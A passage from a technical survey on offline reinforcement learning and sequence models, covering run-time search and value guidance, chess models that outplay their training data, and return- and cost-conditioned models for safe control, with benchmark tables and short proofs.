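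| Partial plan | Rewards so far | Predicted return-to-go | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S → P | −1 | 6 | 5 | Kept |
| S → A | −1 | 5 | 4 | Kept |
| S → B | −1 | −5 | −6 | Dropped |
| S → P → Q | −2 | 7 | 5 | Second |
| S → A → J | −2 | 7.5 | 5.5 | Wins |

The robot moves to A and plans again. The plan through J to G now scores −2 + 10 = 8, and the plan through J to C scores −2 + 7 = 5. The robot goes through J to G and earns 7 in total, two more than the best recorded return. With a beam of one, the search would have dropped A after the first move, and the robot would have followed Run 2 and earned 5.

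The search found the stitched route because the prediction for J did not depend on how the robot got there. A model whose input includes the path so far would predict 6 for S → A → J, because the only run that took that path earned 6 from J onward. That plan would then score 4, and the robot would take the long route. The Trajectory Transformer reads the last five steps, so it could make this mistake. But some of its attention layers attended almost entirely to the previous step, and a version given only one step predicted a simulated humanoid's movements about as well.

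The proof that puts a ceiling at the best recorded return covers a model that copies actions from runs with the commanded return. A search instead chains predicted transitions together, so its limit depends on how accurate the predictions are. If every plan's score is within $\delta$ points of its real return, the plan with the highest score earns at most $2\delta$ less than the truly best plan, because it scored at least as high. In a deterministic world, a search with accurate predictions that is wide enough and looks far enough ahead can earn the best stitched return using only recorded moves. If the search also considers the unopened door from A to the exit, and the network correctly predicts what lies behind it, the robot can earn the true optimum of 9.

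### Benchmark scores, with and without a learned value function

On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, the Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 77.6 for conservative Q-learning. A version of the Trajectory Transformer that rounded the numbers differently averaged 72.6, mostly because of a low score on one HalfCheetah dataset. Search gained at most about four points over return conditioning. The papers on run-time search do not list the best recorded return for these datasets. The highest score on Hopper's medium-replay data was 99.4, about six points above what Omori and colleagues got by cloning the top 10% of runs. Search may therefore have passed the best recorded run there, but not by much.

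The gain was clearer in the ant mazes. Most recorded runs there receive no reward, so the predicted return-to-go is a poor guide. Janner and colleagues replaced it with a Q-function from implicit Q-learning (IQL).

| Method | Average success over five ant mazes |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 11.8% |
| IQL | 63.2% |
| Trajectory Transformer guided by IQL's Q-function | 84.0% |

The same value estimates worked better as a guide for search than as the basis for IQL's own policy. Janner and colleagues suggest that errors in the Q-function affect planning less than they affect policy training. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) supports this more generally, finding that offline reinforcement learning is often limited by the step from value estimates to a policy and by how well the policy generalizes at test time, rather than by the value estimates. Each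 ant-maze run either succeeds or fails, so, as with other such tasks, the result cannot show that search beat the best recorded run.

### Picking the best of several proposals

A simpler method chooses among proposed actions without predicting the future. The sequence model proposes $N$ actions, a value function scores each one, and the program carries out the one with the highest score. *VGAS* (2026), a paper on robot control, names the method of Fujimoto and colleagues as the standard example of this *best-of-N* selection. Their generative model proposes actions similar to the recorded ones.

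Best-of-N can do much better than the best recorded run when a good run needs many actions that are each uncommon in the data. In the four-state example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the behavior policy took the rewarded action in the good branch only 10% of the time, and the best return in a thousand runs was far below the optimum of 19. Suppose a plain imitator proposes 50 actions at each step and an accurate Q-function does the stitching by picking one. The chance that none of the 50 is the rewarded action is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so the agent averages about 18 points.

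The proposals can also come from different commands. In *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the user supplies several target returns, the model outputs an action for each, and the method uses the Q-function to pick one. The user therefore doesn't have to guess the right command, although the method also uses the Q-function during training.

Selection alone cannot produce an action that the model did not propose. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* therefore starts from the Decision Transformer's action $a^0$ and moves it in small steps toward higher estimated value:

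$$a^{i+1} = a^i + \eta\, \nabla_a Q(s, a^i)$$

The program then carries out the action among $a^0, \dots, a^n$ with the highest value. The paper tests this in a world with one state, where an action $a$ earns $1 - a^2$. The data contain only actions with $|a| > 0.5$, so every recorded reward is below 0.75, while the optimum at $a = 0$ earns 1. The Decision Transformer could not move beyond the recorded actions, and a learned command did not help. Following the gradient led to the better actions between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. A return above 0.75 here exceeds both the best recorded return and the best stitched return, which is rare in this literature. The test is favorable because a small network can easily fill the gap in such a smooth curve. On the D4RL tasks, adding the gradient step to Reinformer improved its score everywhere except in one large maze.

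*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses plain cloning to train a policy that turns random noise into an action over several steps. At run time, it steers each step with gradients from a Q-function trained by implicit Q-learning. Over 20 tasks, this did better than earlier run-time methods, including best-of-N, and was competitive with the best method that used values during training.

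### How much each part contributes

The scores so far mix the contributions of the model, the search and the value function. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *M³PC*, separated some of them by running one trained network in three ways. During training, their program hides random parts of recorded runs and the network fills them in. The same network can therefore predict actions from a commanded return, future states from actions, or rewards from both. They plan with it as follows:

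1. The network predicts a range of likely future actions for a commanded return, and the program draws many action sequences from it.
2. The network predicts the states, rewards and returns that would follow each sequence.
3. The program scores each sequence and carries out a weighted average of the first actions, in which those from high-scoring sequences count most.

This is a form of *model-predictive control*, which means planning several steps ahead, acting once and planning again. The table gives averages over six locomotion datasets.

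| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| The network alone, with a commanded return | 62.1 |
| The same network with planning | 66.0 |
| The same network with planning and a learned Q-function | 71.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 64.5 |
| IQL | 66.8 |

Planning added about four points and the Q-function nearly six more. Wen and colleagues did not report results for using the Q-function to choose among actions without planning, so it is unclear whether planning was still necessary once the value estimates were available. When they trained separate networks to choose actions and predict states, planning with the pair did not clearly improve on the action network alone. They conclude that learning both tasks in one network makes planning more effective.

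Planning also raised a real robot arm's success rate at picking up a can to 70%, from 50% with a Decision Transformer. In another test, half the recorded runs put the can in the correct box and half threw it off the table. Given a goal between these two outcomes, the system put the can in a neighboring box. No recorded run had done this, but it did not earn a higher return than the best recorded runs.

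*Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested more of the parts. Its Trajectory Autoencoding Planner (TAP) compresses every three steps of a run into one of 512 codes. A transformer learns which codes tend to follow one another, and a decoder turns a sequence of codes back into states, actions and rewards. Beam search then looks for a sequence with a high predicted return, subtracting a large penalty if the sequence's probability under the data falls below a threshold. The scores below are averages over twelve locomotion datasets, which add a four-legged body to the usual three.

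| Version of TAP | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82.5 |
| Best of 2,048 sampled plans, without beam search | 78.3 |
| Search looks 3 steps ahead instead of 15 | 71.9 |
| High threshold, so the most probable plan wins | 65.8 |
| Threshold so low that the penalty has almost no effect | 57.6 |
| Codes sampled at random, ignoring their probability | 51.3 |

Choosing the most probable plan is a form of imitation, so choosing plans for high returns gained almost 17 points over imitation with the same model. Beam search accounted for only about four of those points, and most of the gain came from sampling many plans and taking the best one. However, the Decision Transformer averaged 81.5 on the same datasets without any search, and IQL averaged 84.1. On these tasks, search and return conditioning seem to give similar improvements.

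TAP is much faster than the Trajectory Transformer, which generates a token for every number in every step. Jiang and colleagues measured the Trajectory Transformer at 1.5 seconds per decision for Hopper and 32 seconds for a robot hand, too slow for a robot that needs 20 decisions per second. TAP took about 0.05 seconds in both cases, because it searches over codes, and a more complex body doesn't require more of them. It also averaged 51.9 on the hand tasks, compared with 20.1 for the Trajectory Transformer.

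### Plans that exploit the model's errors

A search that compares many plans favors those whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose a search compares 256 plans, and half of them resemble the recorded runs. Each of these familiar plans would earn 50, and the model's predictions for them are typically off by 1 point. The other half are unfamiliar. They would earn only 30, and the predictions are typically off by 10 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest prediction among the familiar plans will be about 53 and the highest among the unfamiliar ones about 56. The search will usually choose an unfamiliar plan and earn 30. Comparing more plans makes this worse, because a larger sample tends to contain larger errors.

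TAP's results fit this account. With the probability penalty effectively off, its score on Hopper's medium-replay data fell from 87.3 to 19.9. Jiang and colleagues also found that versions of TAP whose searches found plans with higher predicted returns made larger errors in predicting states. In an ant maze twice the size of the largest standard one, there was too little data to learn good value estimates. Beam search there succeeded 21% and 22% of the time on two datasets, compared with 22% and 26% for sampling a plan. The differences are within the margin of error, but search showed no benefit.

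The usual remedy is to keep the search close to the data. The Trajectory Transformer does this by drawing its actions from the same model that predicts the states, so improbable actions rarely enter the beam. Janner and colleagues compare optimizing actions freely against a learned model to searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a classifier. TAP's probability threshold is stricter. When Jiang and colleagues examined plans drawn from the learned code probabilities, those with higher predicted returns did not necessarily have larger errors. TAP's score on these tasks hardly changed for thresholds between 0.002 and 0.1. Both methods also limit how far the search can depart from recorded behavior.

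Errors can also build up in the model's input. Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* that a Decision Transformer trains on recorded histories but acts on a history it produced itself. After many steps, this history may resemble nothing in the data. In one ball maze, they found that a separate network's errors in predicting the next state rose above their usual range and stayed there for long stretches.

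Gautam and colleagues have the model propose actions from several lengths of history, such as the last 1, 5 or 10 steps. Their method discards any length for which the model's recent prediction errors exceed a limit, set at the 95th percentile of errors on held-out recorded runs. A value function then chooses among the remaining actions. They compared this with letting the value function choose among all the lengths, using the same trained model. In the same maze, the filter cut the longest stretch of high error to about an eighth and improved the return. They note that the limit has no statistical guarantee once the model is acting, because each state depends on the model's own earlier actions.

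### Searches that count on good luck

Search can also choose badly when the model predicts every outcome correctly, because it treats chance outcomes as if it could select them the way it selects actions. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one decision. Action 1 earns 10 or −10 with equal probability, and action 2 earns 6 or 4, for an average of 5. A search that ranks complete predicted futures picks action 1 because one of those futures earns 10, even though the action earns 0 on average. A Decision Transformer with a command of 10 makes the same choice, for the reason the theory gives.

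The test was a simple driving task in which a car follows another car for ten seconds, earning reward for distance and losing 100 points if it crashes. Half the time the car in front brakes hard, which the follower cannot foresee.

| Method | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned command | 73.4 | 100% |
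| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
| SPLT Transformer | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller that produced the data | 78.6 | 100% |

A wider search earned more on average, but it sometimes picked plans in which the car in front happened not to brake.

The SPLT Transformer, their solution, uses two separate networks. One generates possible plans for the agent and the other generates possible behavior of the rest of the world. Each has a small set of codes, so there are at most 16 plans and 16 futures. The program predicts the return for every combination and picks the plan with the best worst case:

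$$\max_{\text{plans}} \; \min_{\text{futures}} \; \hat R(\text{plan}, \text{future})$$

In the one-decision example, the worst case is −10 for action 1 and 4 for action 2, so the method picks action 2. In both the driving task and a realistic driving simulator, it matched the best controller in the data but did not beat it. On the harder of two tests in the simulator, the SPLT Transformer scored 68.5, the Trajectory Transformer 55.7, and the autopilot that recorded the data 70.1.

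Planning for the worst case can't distinguish the two gambles in the earlier example, since both can return 0, but averaging over the possible futures can. *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) does this with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind many game-playing programs. Its planner, L-MAP, compresses short sequences of actions into codes, as TAP does. It builds a tree of possible action sequences, samples several outcomes for each, and averages the returns. It mostly searches the sequences with the highest averages, but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

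The table compares average scores on Hopper and Walker with random dynamics and on the nine standard locomotion datasets, where the dynamics are deterministic.

| Method | Random dynamics | Deterministic dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| L-MAP | 68.6 | 79.7 |
| TAP | 52.5 | 70.8 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 46.3 | 78.9 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 61.5 | 77.6 |

L-MAP beat the Trajectory Transformer by 22 points with random dynamics and by less than one point without them, which is consistent with the difference coming from averaging over luck. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (2026) uses a similar tree search and also credits averaging with making the choice of action less sensitive to a single noisy prediction. Its search favors actions that are probable under the learned model but can depart from the recorded behavior when the predicted returns are high enough.

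## Models of human play and writing

Chess databases and internet text record the behavior of many people, who make different mistakes. A model trained to imitate all of them can sometimes do better than any one of them, without a commanded return, search, or value estimates.

### Chess models trained on weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers on records of online chess games. Each learned to predict the next character in a record, which lists the moves and the result. The models received no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings. They trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively.

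A model of this kind assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and a setting called *temperature* controls how the program draws from those probabilities. A temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move about as often as the recorded players would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

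Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at levels rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140. At a temperature of 0.001, the model capped at 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the model capped at 1300 reached about 1500. The third model did not exceed its cap. The first model exceeded its cap by a large margin, since under the standard rating formula a player with a 450-point lead scores about 93% against the weaker player.

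The comparison uses ratings rather than the best recorded return, which in chess is a win and so can't be exceeded. A rating summarizes results over many games, so a model rated above the cap on players in its training data typically plays better than the strongest of those players typically do.

### Three players and a vote

Suppose three players face the same position. Each has a favorite mistake there, and each plays the best move less than half the time.

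| | Best move | Mistake X | Mistake Y | Mistake Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 3 | 35% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Average of the three | 40% | 18% | 20% | 22% |

A perfect imitator of all three players learns the bottom row. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, which is worse than Player 1. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved more generally that if every player contributes equally to the data in every position, the imitator's average reward equals the average of the players' rewards, so it cannot exceed the best player's.

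Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the imitator play the best move 57% of the time, and near 0 it plays it every time. The best move is the most common choice with only 40% of the total because the mistakes are split among three other moves. The same effect occurs with a single player whose mistakes are random, because that player still makes the correct move more often than any other.

The vote fails when the players share a mistake. If all three preferred mistake X, their average would put 40% on the best move and 60% on X. At a temperature near 0, the model would always play X and do worse than any of the three players.

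A command to win could help in that case. If the best move led to a win 80% of the time and X only 20%, the best move's probability would rise from 40% to 73% under Bayes' rule. But one move often has little influence on the result of a game between weak players. With win rates of 55% and 45%, the best move's probability would rise only to 45%, and a vote would still choose X.

Averaging also differs from stitching, although both can produce a game that nobody ever played. Averaging picks the most common move in each position and ignores what followed it. In the maze, one run left J for C and another left it for G, so a vote is a tie, while stitching finds the better exit. Averaging doesn't extrapolate either, since it can only favor a move that the model already considers likely. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues similarly say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions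 beyond a human expert.

### How well the vote explains the chess results

The measurements fit this account fairly well. At near-zero temperature, the model capped at 1000 played one of Stockfish's top choices more often, and it played Stockfish's first choice on 29.6% of moves, up from 22.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The researchers conclude that most of the improvement comes from a few positions where a blunder would decide the game.

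They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its data. In common positions, the recorded moves became more alike as the rating cap rose. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 with random mistakes added, but that this doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. Stronger players presumably share more of their remaining mistakes.

Another possible explanation is that all three models share a limit, since the two that beat their caps reached about the same rating. The models played without seeing the board, and a game counted as lost if a model produced no legal move in five attempts. A model that often loses track of the pieces will have a limited rating, however good the majority's moves are.

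The theory also assumes that the data show what every player would do in every position. In real chess data, most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once, so the network would have to combine moves from similar positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that its internal representations group positions by who is winning. This makes it plausible that the network combines moves this way, but does not show that doing so causes the gain.

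### Specialists and joined facts

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied these effects in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* using invented facts, so they knew exactly what each source believed. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated expert a partly wrong copy, and trained language models on paragraphs the experts wrote.

In the first experiment, the experts' errors were independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model got more than 80% of questions right at temperature 0 but stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1. The correct answer can be the most common one without a majority. On a typical question, about 20 experts give it, while the other 80 scatter their answers. If there are 50 plausible wrong answers, each comes from fewer than two experts on average.

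Real people often share misconceptions, so a vote is not always safe. The second experiment relied on specialization instead. Each expert knew some areas well and mostly wrote about those. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues proved that a plain imitator can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x(a)$ is how well expert $a$ answers question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the text on that question that $a$ wrote. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who wrote more about it. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text on their own field. On a test split evenly between the fields, each of them scores 50%. An imitator scores 90% even without a low temperature. This does not contradict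 the earlier proof, which assumed equal shares on every question.

In the experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and the experts kept to their areas, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. However, at least one expert knew each answer, so every answer the models gave was already in their data.

The third experiment comes closest to stitching. One expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, while no expert knows both facts. The author corresponds to room J, where two recorded routes cross. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert knew. They then asked it two-step questions that required combining two experts' knowledge.

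| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple statistical shortcuts | 20% |
| Model that answers directly | 34% |
| Same, with more varied phrasing in the single facts | 37% |
| Model that first writes out the intermediate step | over 60% |

The model knew nearly all the single facts but lacked the ability to combine them. Writing out the middle step helped a lot. Once the author's name is written down, the second question is an ordinary one that some expert could answer, much as RvS can switch from one run to another where they cross. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out the discovery of skills that none of the sources had, which would be the counterpart of the unopened door in the maze.

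### Telling a game model how strong to be

Many models of human play take a player's rating as an input. A stated rating resembles a commanded return, but it describes the player rather than the outcome. The difference matters in two-player games, where a win can reflect either good play or a weak opponent. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of learning the strategy game StarCraft II from recorded games, points out that the winner of a game between two weak players would consistently lose to the loser of a game between two professionals.

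The same study trained an imitation agent on win and loss labels and then told it to win, but the agent seemed to ignore the label. The researchers attribute this to unpredictable opponents and the inability to stitch. The theory of return conditioning predicts both problems. They describe their rating-conditioned imitators as "a smoothed version of all the policies that generated the dataset". Methods that learned from rewards played clearly better.

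Conditioning a chess model on a rating measurably affects its play but does not guarantee that it plays at that rating. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model, Allie, on 91 million online games with both players' ratings as input, and tested it in 7,483 games against people. The table gives its measured strength against opponents rated about 2500.

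| Version of Allie | Measured rating |
|---|---|
| Told the opponent's rating, moves drawn at random from its probabilities | 2136 |
| Told 2500, always plays its most probable move | 2260 |
| Looks ahead equally far on every move | 2318 |
| Looks ahead further where a person would think longer | 2528 |

Choosing the most probable move gained 124 points over random draws, but Allie still fell 240 points short of the rating it was given. This fits the idea that a vote removes less error from strong players' moves. Only search closed the gap. The value estimates used in the search came entirely from the results of human games, so Allie reached grandmaster strength without learning from a chess engine. But its rating of 2528 was about what the user asked for, and the rating scale in training ran up to 3000, so Allie did not outplay the humans it learned from.

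Lowering the rating given to a chess model seems to change how the model uses its knowledge more than what knowledge it contains. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human moves at a given rating. They chose positions where it blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one. Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal states with about 96% accuracy at every rating. Retraining only the output layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%.

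That gain came from recovering skill the model already had. The new output layer was trained on moves that Maia-2 found at its highest rating, and in the top band of the comparison it improved accuracy only from 89.4% to 91.2%. A second method of setting strength is also confined to a range. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) represents each player's style as a vector, and blending a weaker player's vector with a stronger one's produced players of intermediate strength.

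### Ratings above the range

It is hard to find a test of a chess model told to play above every rating in its data. Maia-2 cannot receive such a command, because its highest category covers everyone rated 2000 or more. Its successor Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*, turns a rating $k$ into a point on a line between two learned vectors:

$$e_k = \frac{5000-k}{5000}\,e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}$$

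The strongest human players are rated around 3000, so training covers only the first three fifths of the line. If a user entered 4000, the formula would still produce a vector, but the training data has no games at that rating to determine how the network would respond to it.

In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) attached a language interface to a frozen chess-engine network so that a user can state a rating in words. Move probabilities shifted smoothly with the rating. At ratings far below the range in the training data, play drifted back toward the stronger style of the frozen network. If the same happened above that range, the model might well beat the people in its data, but the strength would come from an engine that learned by playing against itself.

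Other models barely respond to the rating. In *ChessGPT* (2023), changing the rating in a language model's prompt made no noticeable difference to its play. The moves so far may matter more than the stated rating. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) found that a model trained on game records estimates the players' skill internally, and suggests that this estimate influences its next move. In an extreme example from Nicholas Carlini's *Playing chess with large language models* (2023), the prompt lists White's rating as 2900 but begins with a joke opening in which both sides march their kings forward. Carlini argues that the model continues the most likely text and is not trying to win, so a high rating in the header is only one clue among several.

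### Text with quality labels

Language models can train on quality labels in much the same way. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) scores each sentence or line of the training text and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it, depending on whether the score passes a threshold. It then supplies the "good" marker to generate text. *Quark* (2022) uses a larger set of reward markers and places them before the prompt.

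By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model given the "good" marker would write like the examples marked good. Its average quality would match theirs, which is above the average of the whole dataset but below the best examples. The marker also cannot be used to request writing better than any example, because the best sentence in the data has the same marker as one that barely passed. Finer markers narrow the group but do not remove this limit. An actual network might generalize further, for instance if it associated the marker with an unusual kind of author.

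The reported comparisons can't settle whether return-conditioned models exceed the best behavior in their training data. *Quark* compares its model's text with the output of other methods on tasks such as avoiding toxic or negative language. This can show an improvement over an ordinary language model, but many human sentences are already free of toxicity, so a model can't beat the best of them on that measure. As with the robot-arm tasks, the scores can only show improvement over the average.

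Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tried low temperatures on a reading-comprehension test, using language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters. Scores improved, which supports the idea that errors average out in language too. However, they compared each model with itself at other temperatures, and the test had no equivalent of the rating cap. Testing whether a model can write better than its sources would require a known limit on the writers' ability and a quality scale that extends above that limit.

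In 2026, some AI models proved open mathematical problems that nobody who wrote their training text had solved. These proofs do not isolate the effect of conditioning, because reinforcement learning and large-scale sampling may also have contributed.

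## The commanded return as a safety limit

A user can also issue a command to hold a model back. Research on safe reinforcement learning does this with a second number, the *cost*, which is typically 1 for each step on which the robot breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average total cost stays within a limit $\kappa$:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le \kappa$$

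An RCSL model handles this with two commands, a return to earn and a cost. Each recorded action has a cost-to-go label as well as a return-to-go label. At run time, the cost command counts down as the return command does.

### A limit treated as a target

Suppose room A in the maze has a wet floor, and entering it costs 1. Run 1 then earns 4 at a cost of 1, and Run 2 earns 5 at a cost of 0. A user who would tolerate one wet floor might command a return of 5 and a cost of 1. Run 2 would satisfy this user, but no run earned exactly 5 at a cost of exactly 1, so the Bayes formula is undefined for this pair.

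*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces many broken limits to this mismatch. Training teaches the model to match both the commanded return and the commanded cost, but the user wants the highest possible return with the cost under a limit. The paper extends the theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to two commands, so return coverage becomes the probability that a recorded run has exactly the commanded return and the commanded cost. Suppose one run in ten earns the return and one in ten has the cost, but only one in a thousand has both. In the earlier ten-step example, the bound on the mismatch then grows from 1.2 points to about 100 (leaving out a constant), which is too large to be useful because no run can earn more than 10. Asking for a high return at a low cost is therefore unreliable if safe, successful runs are rare.

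Their cost inequality, as printed, limits how far the cost can fall below the command, but safety depends on how far the cost can rise above it. The original proof works in both directions, so the two-sided claim probably holds.

### The Constrained Decision Transformer

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handled impossible pairs of commands by adding relabeled runs to the training data. Their procedure picks a cost at random, then a return higher than any recorded run earned at that cost. It finds the best recorded run whose cost is no higher than the chosen one and adds a copy labeled with the impossible pair. In the maze, a copy of Run 2 would get the labels 5 and 1. The model, called CDT, learns to give up return rather than break the limit. It also outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of a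 single action.

They tested it on five tasks in which a simulated car, drone or ant runs between two boundaries or circles inside a safe region. The cost counts steps outside the boundaries and, in the running tasks, steps above a speed limit. The data came from an agent trained under a gradually loosened cost limit, so it covers a wide range of costs and returns. In the table, a return of 100 equals the best recorded return, and a cost of 1 equals the limit of 10 violations per run.

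| Method | Average return | Average cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT without relabeled runs | 85.0 | 1.54 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT with a single predicted action | 86.0 | 4.55 | 4 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost command | 86.4 | 4.42 | 5 of 5 |
| Cloning only the safe runs | 71.0 | 0.39 | 0 of 5 |

Four other offline methods exceeded the cost limit on two to five tasks each. A Decision Transformer with only a cost command added exceeded it on every task. On one of them, where a car runs between boundaries, that model averaged 100.7, which beat the best recorded return by less than 1% of the range of returns in the data, but at almost 12 times the permitted cost. Such direct comparisons with the best recorded return are rare.

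Liu, Guo and colleagues then changed the cost command without retraining. The achieved cost followed the command closely and stayed below it. When they commanded a higher cost than any in the data, the curves leveled off. A cloned policy that received the limit as an extra input did worse with such commands. Its cost rose sharply on one task, and its return dropped on others.

The return command also affects safety. In experiments with the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), researchers kept the cost command fixed and raised the commanded return step by step. The version trained without relabeled runs incurred increasing cost until it exceeded the limit, while full CDT stayed within it. A user of an ordinary two-command model could therefore cause a violation by asking for too much reward, even without changing the cost command. The researchers acknowledge that badly chosen commands can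 still hurt CDT's performance, that it has no rigorous safety guarantee, and that reaching zero violations remains hard.

### Harder tasks

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a larger test led by the same first author, was less favorable to CDT. It averages results over three cost limits per task. CDT exceeded the limit on 10 of the 23 tasks in the main table, including 9 of the 12 in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push objects. A policy cloned from only the safe runs exceeded it on 4 of the 23, usually with a lower return. According to the benchmark's analysis, CDT struggles with complex tasks in highly random environments. Randomness can also mislead the relabeling, because the best "safe" run in the data may have started from a lucky position. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore filter out runs with suspiciously good combinations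 of return and cost.

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point to another reason a model may break the limit. A model with a cost command of 20 learns mainly from runs that cost about 20. Such runs may be scarce, and a model aiming for the limit itself can exceed it through a small error. Their method discards every run above the limit and raises the cost labels of the others so that each starts at 20. A run that cost 5 then starts with a label of 20 and ends with 15 remaining, so the model learns to treat the command as "up to 20".

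This method stayed within the limit on 35 of 38 tasks. On the 21 tasks from one benchmark suite, its average cost was 0.73 of the limit, compared with 1.06 for CDT, but its average return was also lower, at 0.42 compared with 0.54. Because the limit is part of the training data, changing it would seem to require retraining, whereas one of CDT's main advantages is that its limit can be changed without retraining.

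Su and colleagues also prove a guarantee that assumes the model's planned cost is below the limit by some margin. Suppose a run has 200 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step, and a limit of 20. If the planned cost is at most half the limit and the model predicts costs perfectly, the theorem guarantees only a 63% chance of staying within the limit.

### Measuring what each command does

A CDT model that misses its commanded cost is still usable if someone measures the cost it achieves at each command. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) plotted commanded cost against achieved cost for trained models. Some models exceeded the commanded cost, some stayed far below it, and some did both at different commands. Their method, *Provably Lifetime Safe RL* (PLS), keeps the trained network fixed and adjusts only the commanded return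 and cost.

To predict the result of a command nobody has tried, PLS uses a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. It treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal, with similar values at nearby inputs. After a few measurements, it gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every other input. PLS fits one Gaussian process to the achieved return and another to the achieved cost, then works as follows:

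1. Train CDT on recorded data. The robot does not act during this step, so training carries no risk.
2. Start from commands already known to be safe, such as a modest return with a cost of 0 to 5 when the limit is 20.
3. Run the policy for 20 episodes with one command and record the average return and cost.
4. Update both Gaussian processes. For each candidate command, compute a cautious upper bound on cost, which is the estimate plus several standard deviations.
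5. Add commands to the safe set if their upper bound is within the limit. Among the safe commands that could help expand this set, test the most uncertain one next.
6. When the uncertainty is small enough, stop expanding the set and search within it for the highest return. Keep using the best command found.

The number of standard deviations added to the predicted cost depends on how many candidate commands there are and how many tests have taken place. With 100 candidates and a permitted failure probability of 5%, it is about 4.0 at the first test and 5.0 at the tenth. At the first test, a command with a predicted cost of 14 would pass a limit of 20 if the standard deviation were 1, since 14 + 4 = 18, but would fail if it were 2, since 14 + 8 = 22.

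### What the proofs cover

Wachi and colleagues justify the Gaussian process with a theorem about commanded and achieved returns. Let $z$ be the pair of commands, $J(\pi_z)$ the average return and cost achieved, $H$ the length of a run and $n$ the number of recorded runs. Then

$$J(\pi_z) = z + \frac{H^2}{\sqrt{n}}\,\mathcal{F}(z) + \text{bias}$$

up to terms that vanish faster as $n$ grows. Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, and it is smooth under suitable conditions. The theorem has three main requirements:

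- *Near-determinism.* Each action usually leads to the same next state, with nearly the same reward and cost. Small continuous variations are allowed, unlike in the earlier theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues.
- *Coverage.* The recorded runs include outcomes around the commanded pair, and their density does not change abruptly nearby.
- *Fit.* The network can closely approximate the ideal conditioned policy, and training behaves regularly enough for standard statistical results to apply.

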